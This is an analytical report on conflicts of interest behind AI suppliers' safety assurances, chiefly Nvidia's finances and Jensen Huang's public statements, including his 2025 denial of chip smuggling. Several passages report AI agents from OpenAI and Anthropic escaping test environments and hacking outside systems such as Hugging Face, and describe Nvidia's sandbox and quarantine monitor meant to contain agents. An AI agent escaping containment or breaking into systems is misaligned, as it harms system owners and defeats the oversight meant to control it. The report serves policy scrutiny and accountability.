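# Financial interest and AI safety assurances: how far suppliers can be believed, and how conflicts of interest are handled

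## What a conflict of interest is and who has one in AI

Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant supplier of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the news site Axios (2026) in July that the prospect of AI ending humanity is "complete nonsense". Critics doubt that he is a neutral judge, since Nvidia sells more chips as AI spreads. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, said in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that "you can't ignore that he's talking his own book", which is investors' slang for praising an asset one owns. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* raised the same doubt. Huang in turn questions the motives of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable models and whose leaders have warned of catastrophe. Hong (2026) took the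 headline *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* from what Huang said about them in a CBS interview.

In both charges, a person's income is the reason to doubt what that person says, but this doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Huang and the heads of the labs could profit from AI and still be right about it. But officials, investors and ordinary users cannot check most claims about AI themselves, so they have reason to care who gains if they believe those claims. People in medicine and public administration have worked on this problem, which they call conflict of interest, for decades.

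### A condition and not an accusation

The usual definition of a conflict of interest goes back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. Writing for doctors in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Thompson (1993) described a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. In 2009, a US Institute of Medicine committee built on this in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, referring instead to circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence. With this wording, nobody has to show that the influence took place.

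A doctor who owns shares in a drug company may have to choose between that company's drug and a rival's. The patient's health is the primary interest and the share price is the secondary one. The conflict exists as soon as the doctor owns the shares and can prescribe the drugs, even if every prescription is the right one. There is nothing wrong with owning shares. The committee regards most secondary interests as legitimate and objects only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Its list of secondary interests also includes career advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, and the committee does not claim that money corrupts more than the other interests.

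Public officials are in the same position, except that their primary interest is the public's. The concept of a conflict of interest can also be applied too broadly to them. Harvard's Ash Center describes an argument by Archon Fung and Thompson, who cite an education economist whom the rules barred from federal policy work on student loans because she was still repaying her own, as tens of millions of Americans are. They argue that such broad rules discredit the sensible ones and could discourage capable people from entering government.

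In the wider sense used in medicine and government, a conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could distort a judgment that others rely on. A supplier's chief executive who advises a government on the dangers of AI has such a conflict. Huang is an example, since Axios describes him as influential with the Trump administration, and he tells policymakers which risks should not lead to restrictions. A strict lawyer might still deny that he has a conflict, because the concept began in fiduciary law, the rules for trustees and others who hold power on someone else's behalf. Huang's duty as a chief executive is to Nvidia and its shareholders, and praising AI serves both them and his own financial interest. This argument seems right about sales talk, but it is weaker when other people treat the speaker's view of safety as they would treat an expert's, as they do with Huang.

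The committee says that a finding of conflict of interest describes a person's situation rather than judging the person, because outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People who are told they have a conflict often take offence, and some reply that they would never let money sway them. Others ask to be judged on their decisions instead of their finances. This is difficult because most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage has occurred. The difficulty is especially serious when the dispute is about extinction.

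The same reasoning protects the person with the conflict. If a secondary interest has biased someone's judgment, the committee treats the case as a different kind of offence, such as malpractice, scientific misconduct or a kickback, each of which requires its own procedure and proof.

An assurance can be false because of bias, deceit or honest error, and a financial interest is a reason to suspect only the first two. In bias, the interest affects the speaker's judgment, often without the speaker noticing. The National Academies' committee cites research suggesting that even small gifts can do this. In deceit, the speaker knows that the statement is false. In honest error, the speaker is wrong for reasons unconnected with money, perhaps because the available data misled everybody. A listener usually cannot tell these apart. Gordon, who made the remark about Huang's book, also said he thinks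 Huang is "genuinely a techno-optimist". The two comments are compatible, because a sincere optimist can be biased, and running a company that AI has made the most valuable in the world may itself make someone sincerely optimistic.

### Who earns what when AI spreads

AI reaches its users through a chain of companies. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides this chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Following a chip is the easiest way to see what each company gains from deployment, which means putting models into use rather than training them.

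A chip designer comes first. Nvidia designs its processors but, as Nvidia explained in its annual report of February 2026, pays other companies to make them. Every use of an AI model takes some processing, so wider deployment brings the designer more orders. A chip manufacturer, such as TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, produces the silicon wafers and gains when those orders fill its factories. A server maker, such as Hon Hai or Wistron, assembles and tests the finished machines and gains with each one it ships. (Huang gave his "complete nonsense" interview at a Wistron plant in Texas, at the opening of a new phase of a factory that makes AI systems for Nvidia.)

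A cloud or data-centre operator, such as Microsoft or CoreWeave, then buys the machines and rents out their capacity, and it needs steady use to recover what it spent. Chip designers, chip manufacturers, server makers and cloud operators are all *suppliers* because they sell the compute, or computing capacity, that AI needs. The lab rents compute, trains a model and sells access to it, so it earns its revenue from deployment, while training is mostly a cost. The business user is at the end of the chain and hopes to save money or offer something new, for example a bank that uses a model to detect fraud. Business users are also among the first to suffer when a model fails, so they have a stronger reason than a chip designer to want the truth about the model's safety.

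Few of the largest companies work in only one part of this chain. Frost and colleagues found that the big listed American AI firms each worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Alphabet designs AI chips, runs Google's cloud business and owns a lab, Google DeepMind, so an Alphabet executive who talks about safety speaks for both a supplier and a lab. Nvidia releases its own AI models and invests in some of its customers.

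People outside the chain have interests too. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells testing and auditing to labs and governments, and that several of their recommendations could expand its market. The US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. According to Nvidia, officials also said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales there, though they published no regulation to that effect. Critics of the labs say safety rules could entrench the labs' market position. Researchers and campaigners who warn about AI may gain attention and standing, which the Institute of Medicine committee would count as secondary interests even when no payment is involved.

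If nearly everyone has an interest, it helps to ask how severe each conflict is. The National Academies' committee judges severity by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be. The likelihood depends on the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on the importance of the primary interest, how many people the harm could affect, and how accountable the person is to others.

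Huang's conflict of interest is serious by almost every measure. He co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it since. In August 2026, the company reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, of which $89.0 billion came from data centres. No outside reviewer has to approve what he says in an interview, and if he is wrong about extinction, the consequences would affect everyone. The heads of the leading labs probably have comparable conflicts. The Irregular employees also have a real conflict, but it concerns a smaller business, and they disclose it in print beside recommendations that any reader can examine. None of this shows who is right about AI, but it suggests that unsupported claims from Huang, and probably from the lab heads, need the most checking.

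### Four kinds of safety assurance

A safety assurance is a public statement that a technology is safe, will be safe, or can be controlled. Suppliers give several kinds, often in the same interview, and each kind needs different evidence.

Hong reported that Huang told CBS there is "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. This is a forecast about the world, so only time can test it, and nobody would be left to hold Huang to it if it failed. Knowing how chips work gives Huang limited authority here, because the outcome also depends on what labs build, what users do with it and how governments respond.

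An engineering claim concerns what a particular system does. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports one from Justin Boitano, a Nvidia vice president, who said the company's new safety platform "could have stopped" OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of the platform's two main parts, OpenShell, confines an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to an isolated environment with restricted access to files, networks and credentials. The other, Sentry, runs outside that environment on separate processors and, according to Nvidia, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to get out. An outsider with the software and a record of the attack could test Boitano's claim by restaging the attack. Nvidia's income would then matter very little, because listeners could rely on the test.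 Until someone independent has run it, they have to rely on Nvidia's word.

Huang says that those who warn of doom have ulterior reasons, though he added that he does not know what they are. The medical committee's view is that outsiders can seldom discover a person's motives. Even proof of a motive would not show that the danger is imaginary, since a lab could exaggerate a real danger for profit. The argument also applies to anyone who makes it, including Huang. He told a Goldman Sachs conference that there was so much talk of cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and Nvidia now has a security product of its own.

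A conditional promise commits the speaker to act if a stated event occurs. Asked whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, Huang answered "It's a hypothetical, but yes", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). To assess such a promise, a listener needs to know who decides that the event has occurred and what the speaker loses by doing nothing. Huang named no test for unsafe AI and no outside judge. He said he would talk to the customer first, and that there is a limit to how far Nvidia judges other companies' use of a general-purpose technology.

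### The standard remedies

Professions and governments have a small stock of ways to deal with a conflict of interest:

- Disclosure means telling the people who rely on a judgment about the interest behind it.
- Recusal means standing aside from a decision in which one has an interest.
- Divestiture means selling the holding that creates the conflict.
- Separation of functions means giving the judgment to a different person or body from the one that earns the money.
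- An independent audit is an inspection by someone whom the company under inspection neither chooses nor pays.
- A legal penalty is a fine, damages or another punishment for a false statement or a broken duty.

Divestiture removes a conflict of interest, recusal keeps the conflicted person out of the decision, and disclosure leaves the conflict in place but warns people about it. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* attributes the popularity of disclosure partly to how little the person who discloses has to change. The National Academies' committee thinks conflict policies work better by preventing and correcting than by punishing.

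The committee would also allow some conflicts. A scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery may know best how to use it safely, so a medical centre might reasonably let that scientist help design an early trial. Suppliers can make a similar case, since few outsiders understand their hardware as well as they do. But the medical centre weighs the risk beforehand and can refuse, while nobody has that power over a chief executive's public remarks about AI. Huang also could not give up his interest in Nvidia's success without giving up his job.

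## How suppliers' income depends on the spread of AI

Huang clearly has a financial interest in Nvidia's success. The size of that interest also matters, as do the events that would raise or lower it, because a supplier that would lose little from a pause in AI development has little reason to argue against one.

### From a user's payment to a chip order

Suppose a law firm pays a lab for a model that reads contracts. The lab uses part of that money to rent computers from a cloud operator, and the rent helps the operator recover what it paid for machines with Nvidia's chips. The law firm's money supports Nvidia's sales, but Nvidia was paid first. The operator ordered the machines months or years earlier because it forecast demand from customers like the law firm.

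Suppliers' income depends on what people expect of AI as well as on how much they use it, because much of the money comes from investors. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said that venture capital funding for AI had passed $400 billion in the first half of the year and that roughly 70% of such funding goes on compute. That would put at least $280 billion of investors' money into compute. A public assurance that AI is safe can therefore be worth money to a supplier if it keeps investors confident, even when it doesn't change how much people use AI.

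Nvidia receives a large part of what operators spend. Huang told analysts on the same call that a data centre now costs about $60 billion per gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. About $40 billion of that can go to Nvidia when the operator buys its newest systems, up from about $18 billion two generations earlier.

### Chips for training and chips for running models

Training a model takes a great deal of compute for a limited time. Running the finished model, called inference, takes compute for as long as anyone uses it. Nvidia's quarterly reports sort data-centre sales by type of customer, so they don't show how sales divide between training and inference.

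Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said customers can use the same Nvidia system to prepare data, train models and then run agents. He also estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using a model directly, so inference could grow very quickly even if the number of users did not.

A ban on new training runs would free chips for running existing models, so suppliers might lose few sales as long as users wanted more capacity than cloud companies had. A rule that kept models away from users would cost suppliers more. The difference shrinks over several years, because people buy more AI as models improve, and models improve mainly through training. Nvidia may also face more competition in inference. An analyst pointed out on the call that OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own chips, and Huang replied that many such chips do only inference, for one cloud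 or one service.

### What a 10% fall would cost Nvidia

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, about double that of a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of the total, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Net income was $65.3 billion. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, which is a week longer than usual.

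If data-centre sales had been 10% lower, Nvidia would have lost about $10.8 billion of revenue in that quarter. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If those costs had fallen in step with sales, gross profit would have dropped by about $8.1 billion. At the previous quarter's tax rate of 16.5%, net income would have dropped by about $6.7 billion, or a tenth. The quarter would still have set a revenue record, because revenue had grown by $19.6 billion in three months.

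Nvidia's production costs might not fall in step with its revenue, however, because it commits to buying components and factory capacity years ahead. These commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in November, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them. In the spring of 2025, after the US government limited exports of the H20, a chip designed for China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations.

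### A few large buyers

Nvidia (2026) also reports how much it depends on its largest customers. One direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue in the three months to July. Over the half-year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%, or 44% between them. Five customers owed 70% of the money Nvidia was waiting to collect.

These percentages are hard to match to well-known companies. A direct customer may be a server maker or distributor that buys chips for somebody else, and Nvidia can only estimate what its indirect customers buy. It says some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue. It also says "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia does not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

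Kress answers worries about customer concentration by pointing to buyers other than the hyperscalers, the largest cloud firms. In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products and everyone else bought $47.5 billion. The two groups are less separate than these figures suggest, because the second includes smaller clouds, and Kress said in August that hyperscalers were renting capacity from them to add to their own. A safety rule that halted one or two leading labs could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales to several customers at once.

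### Suppliers that own part of their customers

In July 2026, Nvidia held equity investments of $99 billion, up from about $40 billion in January. Its holdings include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as cloud operators such as CoreWeave. Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into the leading AI labs, according to Colette Kress, its chief financial officer. It had also promised to invest another $25 billion, which its *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* describes as focused on AI model makers, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private companies.

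These holdings already affect Nvidia's profits. Gains on shares, mostly on paper, came to $23.7 billion in the first half of the fiscal year, about a sixth of its profit before tax. Nvidia now gains both when its customers buy chips and when they become more valuable.

Cloud operators have similar ties. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google also owns shares in it. Fortune (2025) reported in November on a deal in which Nvidia and Microsoft invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

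In October 2025 AMD, a rival chip designer, gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. So the head of a lab may also have a reason to want a supplier to do well.

### The charge that the money is circular

Critics say some of this money travels in a circle. Nvidia invests in a lab, the lab rents compute from a cloud operator, the operator buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records a sale that its own cash helped fund. The sale makes demand for AI look stronger, which raises the value of Nvidia's shares and of its stake in the lab.

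Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that this was not circular. "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in," he said, as Axios reported. Kress had told analysts in August that the investments in labs were a small fraction of the cash Nvidia expected to generate over the same period, that use of the labs' products was growing very quickly, and that other customers could take over the chips if necessary.

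Nvidia's accounts support part of this. In the six months to July, the company invested $42.4 billion in shares and took in $177.8 billion of revenue. Even if every dollar it invested had returned as a chip order, which is unlikely, that would explain less than a quarter of its sales, so most of the demand must come from elsewhere. But the same figures give a ratio of about one to four, far from Huang's one to a hundred. Some investments may bring in orders for years, and Huang may not have meant the ratio literally, since his audience laughed.

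Nvidia also supports its customers in ways other than buying their shares. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. In return, the campus will house only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia has also promised to take up to $36 billion of capacity from smaller cloud companies if they can't rent it to others, and it may receive part of their rental income when they can. "We get paid twice," Kress said of this arrangement. She expects labs that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet to account for about a quarter of its business next year.

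Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's financial support for its customers had held down its share price, and Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, described Nvidia as turning from technology to finance.

The dispute is mainly about whether AI is a financial bubble rather than whether it is safe, but the investments and guarantees also increase what Nvidia could lose from a strict safety rule. If a regulator stopped OpenAI from deploying its models, Nvidia could lose chip sales and its OpenAI shares could fall in value. Once the Ohio guarantees take effect, it might also have to cover some of OpenAI's rent. Huang told the Goldman audience, "I'm not taking any risks," but in its filing, where a false statement can lead to a lawsuit, Nvidia lists customer insolvency and government regulation among the risks of these arrangements.

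### Executives' shares and operators' debts

Huang's personal interest is mostly in shares. He has held between 3% and 4% of Nvidia in recent years, and the company had 24.1 billion shares outstanding in August. Nvidia paid an average of about $209 a share to buy back stock in the July quarter. At that price, a 3% holding is worth about $150 billion. It also pays about $180 million in dividends each quarter. If a safety rule cut the share price by 10%, the holding would lose about $15 billion.

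Less senior employees also have shares at stake. In July, Nvidia's staff were still due 168 million shares, worth about $35 billion at the same price, as part of their pay. An engineer who tests the company's safety software may well be due some of them.

Data-centre operators are usually smaller than Nvidia and less able to withstand weaker demand than they expected. They borrow to buy chips, sign long leases on buildings and power, and must keep paying even if customers leave. The leases behind the Ohio guarantees run for 20 years each. According to Kress, lenders usually want a long-term customer to commit to an operator's entire capacity before they finance a data centre, which is why Nvidia now offers smaller cloud companies a minimum income.

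A cloud operator with $100 million of rental income and $80 million of interest, rent and other fixed costs would make a profit of $20 million. If its rental income fell by 10%, its costs would stay the same and its profit would halve. The same fall in sales would cut Nvidia's profit by only about a tenth, so the head of a heavily indebted cloud operator may have even more reason than Huang to fear a slowdown.

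### Which safety measures would cut sales

Safety measures could lower or raise suppliers' income, because some would reduce the use of compute and others would add to it. Nvidia warns in its filing that restrictions on its ability to support other companies' AI models could materially affect its business. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, assuming nothing else changes.

| Measure | Likely effect on suppliers' sales | Reason |
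| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause on deploying new models | Fall | Labs earn less and need less capacity to serve users |
| Pause on training new models | Small fall at first, larger later | Operators can use the chips to run existing models, but demand grows more slowly without better ones |
| Legal limit on compute | Fall | The limit restricts the largest orders directly |
| Export limits | Fall, unless other buyers take the chips | The supplier loses a market and may be left with unsuitable stock |
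| Licensing of labs | Probably a fall | Approval takes time and some labs may not get it |
| More testing before release | Unclear | Tests use compute, but a model earns nothing from the public while it waits |
| AI systems that monitor other AI | Rise | Each monitor needs compute of its own |
| Security products | Rise | Suppliers sell some of these products and the hardware they run on |

Huang's proposals tend to come from the bottom of this table. In October he argued that AI should monitor AI and concluded, "So we should accelerate AI technology," The Straits Times reported. Nvidia's $250 million gift to British safety research consists of time on advanced computers. The gift is too small to matter commercially, since Nvidia takes in that much revenue in about five hours. His argument for AI monitors matters more, because it gives people who worry about AI a reason to buy more of it.

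The proposal could still be right. Someone with no shares in Nvidia could also believe that only AI is fast enough to watch AI. Huang has also backed holding back AI that isn't ready, which could delay sales. *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If it's not ready, just hold it back." At the same summit, he projected that chip sales would double. A more revealing test would be whether a supplier supports a measure that clearly reduces its sales, such as a limit on compute, when the evidence favours one.

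### Whether a modest slowdown would cost much

At present, suppliers might lose less from a slowdown than the table suggests, because Nvidia can't make as many chips as its customers want. In August, Kress said customers' forecasts implied that sales would double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but she expected supply to limit growth to about 70%. On those figures, Nvidia could sell just as many chips even if demand were 15% below forecast. The company has since raised its growth forecast to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

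The chip shortage also weakens the idea that safety measures would bring suppliers more business. If every chip has a buyer, a lab that runs more monitors has to take the chips from some other use. Nvidia might be able to raise prices, but it could not sell many more chips until supply caught up.

The cushion may be smaller than it appears. It depends on customers' own forecasts, and buyers in a shortage often order more than they need in the hope of getting enough. Nvidia warns that demand estimates can be inaccurate. A smaller queue could also make Nvidia's planned price increases harder to sustain. Most of its supply commitments in July fell due within about two and a half years, so a longer slowdown could leave it paying for parts it did not need.

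Investors value Nvidia on the sales they expect in later years, so the announcement of a slowdown could cost Huang billions of dollars in a day, even if current sales held steady. A short, limited slowdown would probably do little harm to Nvidia's revenue, but its executives would still have reason to oppose it.

### Whether fear of an accident keeps suppliers honest

A serious AI accident would hurt suppliers too. Governments might close data centres, customers might cancel orders, and Nvidia's shares in the labs could become worthless. A supplier that considered its long-term profit would want to prevent such an accident.

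A rough calculation suggests that this motive should be strong. At the July buyback price, Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion. Suppose an accident would destroy all of that value, and a slowdown that made the accident less likely would cost Nvidia a tenth of one quarter's data-centre sales, or about $6.7 billion of profit. Shareholders would gain on average if the slowdown reduced the probability of the accident by more than 0.13 percentage points, or about one chance in 750. A year-long slowdown would have to reduce it by about half a percentage point. Anyone who shared the fears of some lab researchers would think either slowdown well worth the lost profit.

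Whether a precaution is worth paying for depends almost entirely on how likely the danger is. Huang puts the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero, and for someone who believes that, even a cheap precaution is a waste of money. His financial interest could bias his judgment just by making the danger seem smaller to him than it is.

The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else. The public could lose far more than the value of the shares, which is the most that shareholders can lose, so the public should be willing to give up more for the same reduction in risk. A supplier that withheld chips on its own might not reduce the risk, because a rival could sell chips instead. Shareholders would also keep any profit paid out before an accident. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders through buybacks and dividends in the October quarter alone.

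Finally, a supplier may want to prevent accidents without wanting to talk openly about the risks. It could spend heavily on safety and still tell the public that there is no danger, because fear leads customers to buy less AI and voters to ask for restrictions.

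## What suppliers have said about AI safety and how it has held up

Huang talked about AI safety throughout 2026, while he had a great deal to lose from a slowdown. Investigators and engineers can check his assurances about chips and software, but nobody can yet check those about the future. The table lists his main assurances, along with a 2025 denial that later caused him trouble.

| Date | Statement from Huang or Nvidia | Kind of assurance | Position in early December 2026 |
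| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | There is no evidence that anyone is diverting AI chips | Factual claim, closest to an engineering claim | Huang now believes that smuggling is happening |
| January 2026 | People who bring governments end-of-the-world stories may have other aims | Charge about motives | Outsiders can't settle it |
| July | The end of humanity and the loss of half of American jobs are "complete nonsense" | Forecast | Open, with no deadline |
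| Late summer | Labs that feel out of control should pause or pace themselves | Condition addressed to labs | OpenAI announced a training pause in September |
| September | There is a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 | Forecast | Open until 2031 |
| September | Labs with no way to contain their experiments must shut down | Condition addressed to labs | OpenAI and Anthropic still operate after escapes |
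| September | Nvidia's safety platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach | Engineering claim | Press reports of the launch mention no test |

### Huang's statements through the year

In January, Huang complained on the podcast No Priors that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*, he also conceded that the pessimists were saying "a lot of very sensible things". But he argued that if 90% of the message is doom, people will be too scared to invest in the work that makes AI safer and more useful.

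Huang sounded more certain in July. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* quotes him dismissing both extinction and mass job losses, and he said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. Later that summer, President Trump phoned him on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang did not call it a hoax himself, but said that apocalyptic predictions had no basis in science and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recounts in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

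At a Scottish summit convened by King Charles, Huang said developers should hold back AI that wasn't ready, Betz reported on 17 September. In a CBS excerpt released the next day, he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else. In an interview with the podcaster Ezra Klein, which The New York Times published on 23 September, he said that if labs say they have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, also reports that he backed third-party safety auditors.

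Dina thinks Huang's CBS remark is the opposite of his earlier advice to labs. The two are compatible if he means that labs should hurry while they control their models and stop if they lose control. He told CBS something close to that: "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". His forecast did become more certain, though. A prediction can come true even if it lacks scientific support, so Huang needs much more evidence to say the chance is zero than to say nobody has shown it to be high.

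### The reasons he gives

Hong reported that at a G20 event in early September, Huang compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. The comparison works well for many kinds of failure. Engineers couldn't have designed a modern car's safety features before there were cars, because they learned what to fix from years of driving and crashes. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, people can similarly investigate what happened and change the design. But the comparison fails for human extinction, the danger Huang most wants to dismiss, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

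He told the same audience that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. Officials can measure whether a rule reduces a harm that has already happened, but they can't tell whether a rule against a hypothetical harm is useful, and companies have to pay to comply either way.

By this standard, however, the case for new rules became stronger during 2026. According to *Nvidia releases AI safety software* (Nellis, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating numerous cases in which their agents hacked into commercial and government systems. Huang still rejects broad safety regulation and treats these incidents as an engineering problem. According to *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026), he is not against all regulation but calls the present argument a "distraction". He could also argue that the law already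 deals with actual harm. He told Klein that companies shipping unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability.

Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who has put the chance of societal destruction at 10%. Huang called this irresponsible and pointed out that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists. Hospitals still employ them. The example is a good one because Hinton understood the technology as well as anyone. He was right that computers would become good at reading scans, but wrong about what would follow in hospitals, where radiologists do more than read scans. Huang had made the same distinction between a task and a job on the January podcast. Forecasts of extinction also depend on several steps between what a model can do and what happens in the world, and an expert on models may misjudge any of them.

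Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists is a reason to be less certain, but Huang responds by becoming completely certain of the opposite. Huang is also forecasting, and he has no obvious advantage over Hinton in predicting what happens outside the laboratory.

Huang said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking that its designs work and 20% into the designs themselves. He said most labs put 80% into making models more capable, and he expects them to reverse this. This is a serious criticism of the labs from someone who sells to them, and many people who fear AI would agree with it.

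He added that the compute used for evaluation could grow tenfold. If a lab now divides its compute as Huang divides effort, 80 of every 100 units go to capability and 20 to evaluation. Ten times as much evaluation would take 200 units. If that were 80% of the total, the lab would need 250 units, with 50 left for capability. It would do over a third less capability work but buy two and a half times as much compute. Huang probably didn't intend his numbers to be combined this way, and effort is not the same as compute. Still, the calculation shows that a supplier can favour both slower progress in capabilities and higher chip sales.

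Engineers verify a chip against a specification of what it should do, but nobody has a complete specification of how a general-purpose AI model should behave. A lab could therefore devote 80% of its effort to testing and still not know what it had failed to test.

### Suppliers who have taken the danger more seriously

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has taken a different view from Huang's. In May 2023, he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He signed it even though Microsoft already had much to gain from the spread of AI.

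In the same month, Microsoft proposed "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. Operators would have to be able to slow or switch off such a system, and could run it only in licensed data centres. The licensing requirement may favour Microsoft, which owns the kind of data centre that could obtain a licence, because smaller competitors might find it harder to qualify. Both examples are over three years old, and neither committed Microsoft to selling less compute.

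### The denial that chips were reaching China

American export controls ban the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but buyers can get around them through diversion, in which someone buys the chips legally in another country and passes them on. On 17 May 2025, Nvidia CEO Huang told Bloomberg News in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's flagship at the time, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. He also said that customers monitor themselves carefully because they know the rules and want to keep buying from Nvidia (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*).

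Neither reason was strong. A smuggler can send a two-ton machine as freight, and a customer who profits from reselling chips has good reason to hide the resale. Singapore was already investigating possible breaches. Huang also had an interest in the answer, because Trump had just decided to scrap rules meant to prevent diversion, and Huang was publicly welcoming the decision.

The evidence grew over the following year. Before the Computex trade show in 2026, Huang urged Super Micro, a server maker and long-standing partner, to tighten its export compliance. Techstrong.it (2026) reported that this followed legal action in the United States and Taiwan over the smuggling of Nvidia-powered machines to China. In July, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Axios that it was investigating possible violations involving Blackwell chips.

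On 3 December, Huang told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee in testimony, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China.

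Huang said in his defence that the smuggling happens further down the supply chain, after computer makers have bought Nvidia's chips and built them into systems for data centres. He said the people who finally use the chips are "not my customers" and that identifying them is a real problem. He testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. A company can easily meet that standard if it asks its customers few questions. Huang did describe new efforts to find out more, including compliance posts and Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps to verify where chips are, although he said that not every customer or country would accept it.

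After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made clear that the company complied with export law. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang in her opening statement of lying repeatedly about sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Like money, a personal relationship of that kind can be a secondary interest.

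The testimony doesn't prove that Huang knew of any smuggling in May 2025. His statement that month can also be read more narrowly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'There's no evidence'* (2025) took him to be talking about Grace Blackwell systems, and the quoted testimony doesn't specify which chips the smuggled computers contain. But he spoke of "any" diversion, and his statement has not held up as a broad assurance.

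The question was about Huang's own products, which he should have known more about than almost anyone. He treated a lack of evidence as grounds for confidence while an investigation was still going on. He reasons similarly when he goes from saying that predictions of doom lack a scientific basis to saying that the chance of doom is zero. His claim about his products is only one case, but it is the clearest test so far of an assurance from him.

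### Whether Nvidia's platform could have stopped the breach

On 28 September, Nvidia released the Open Agent Safety Platform. Nvidia's Justin Boitano said it could have stopped OpenAI's agents when they escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. He began with "From what we know" and added the condition "if it was being used in frontier labs for model evaluation early on", but several of the resulting articles changed "could have" to "would have".

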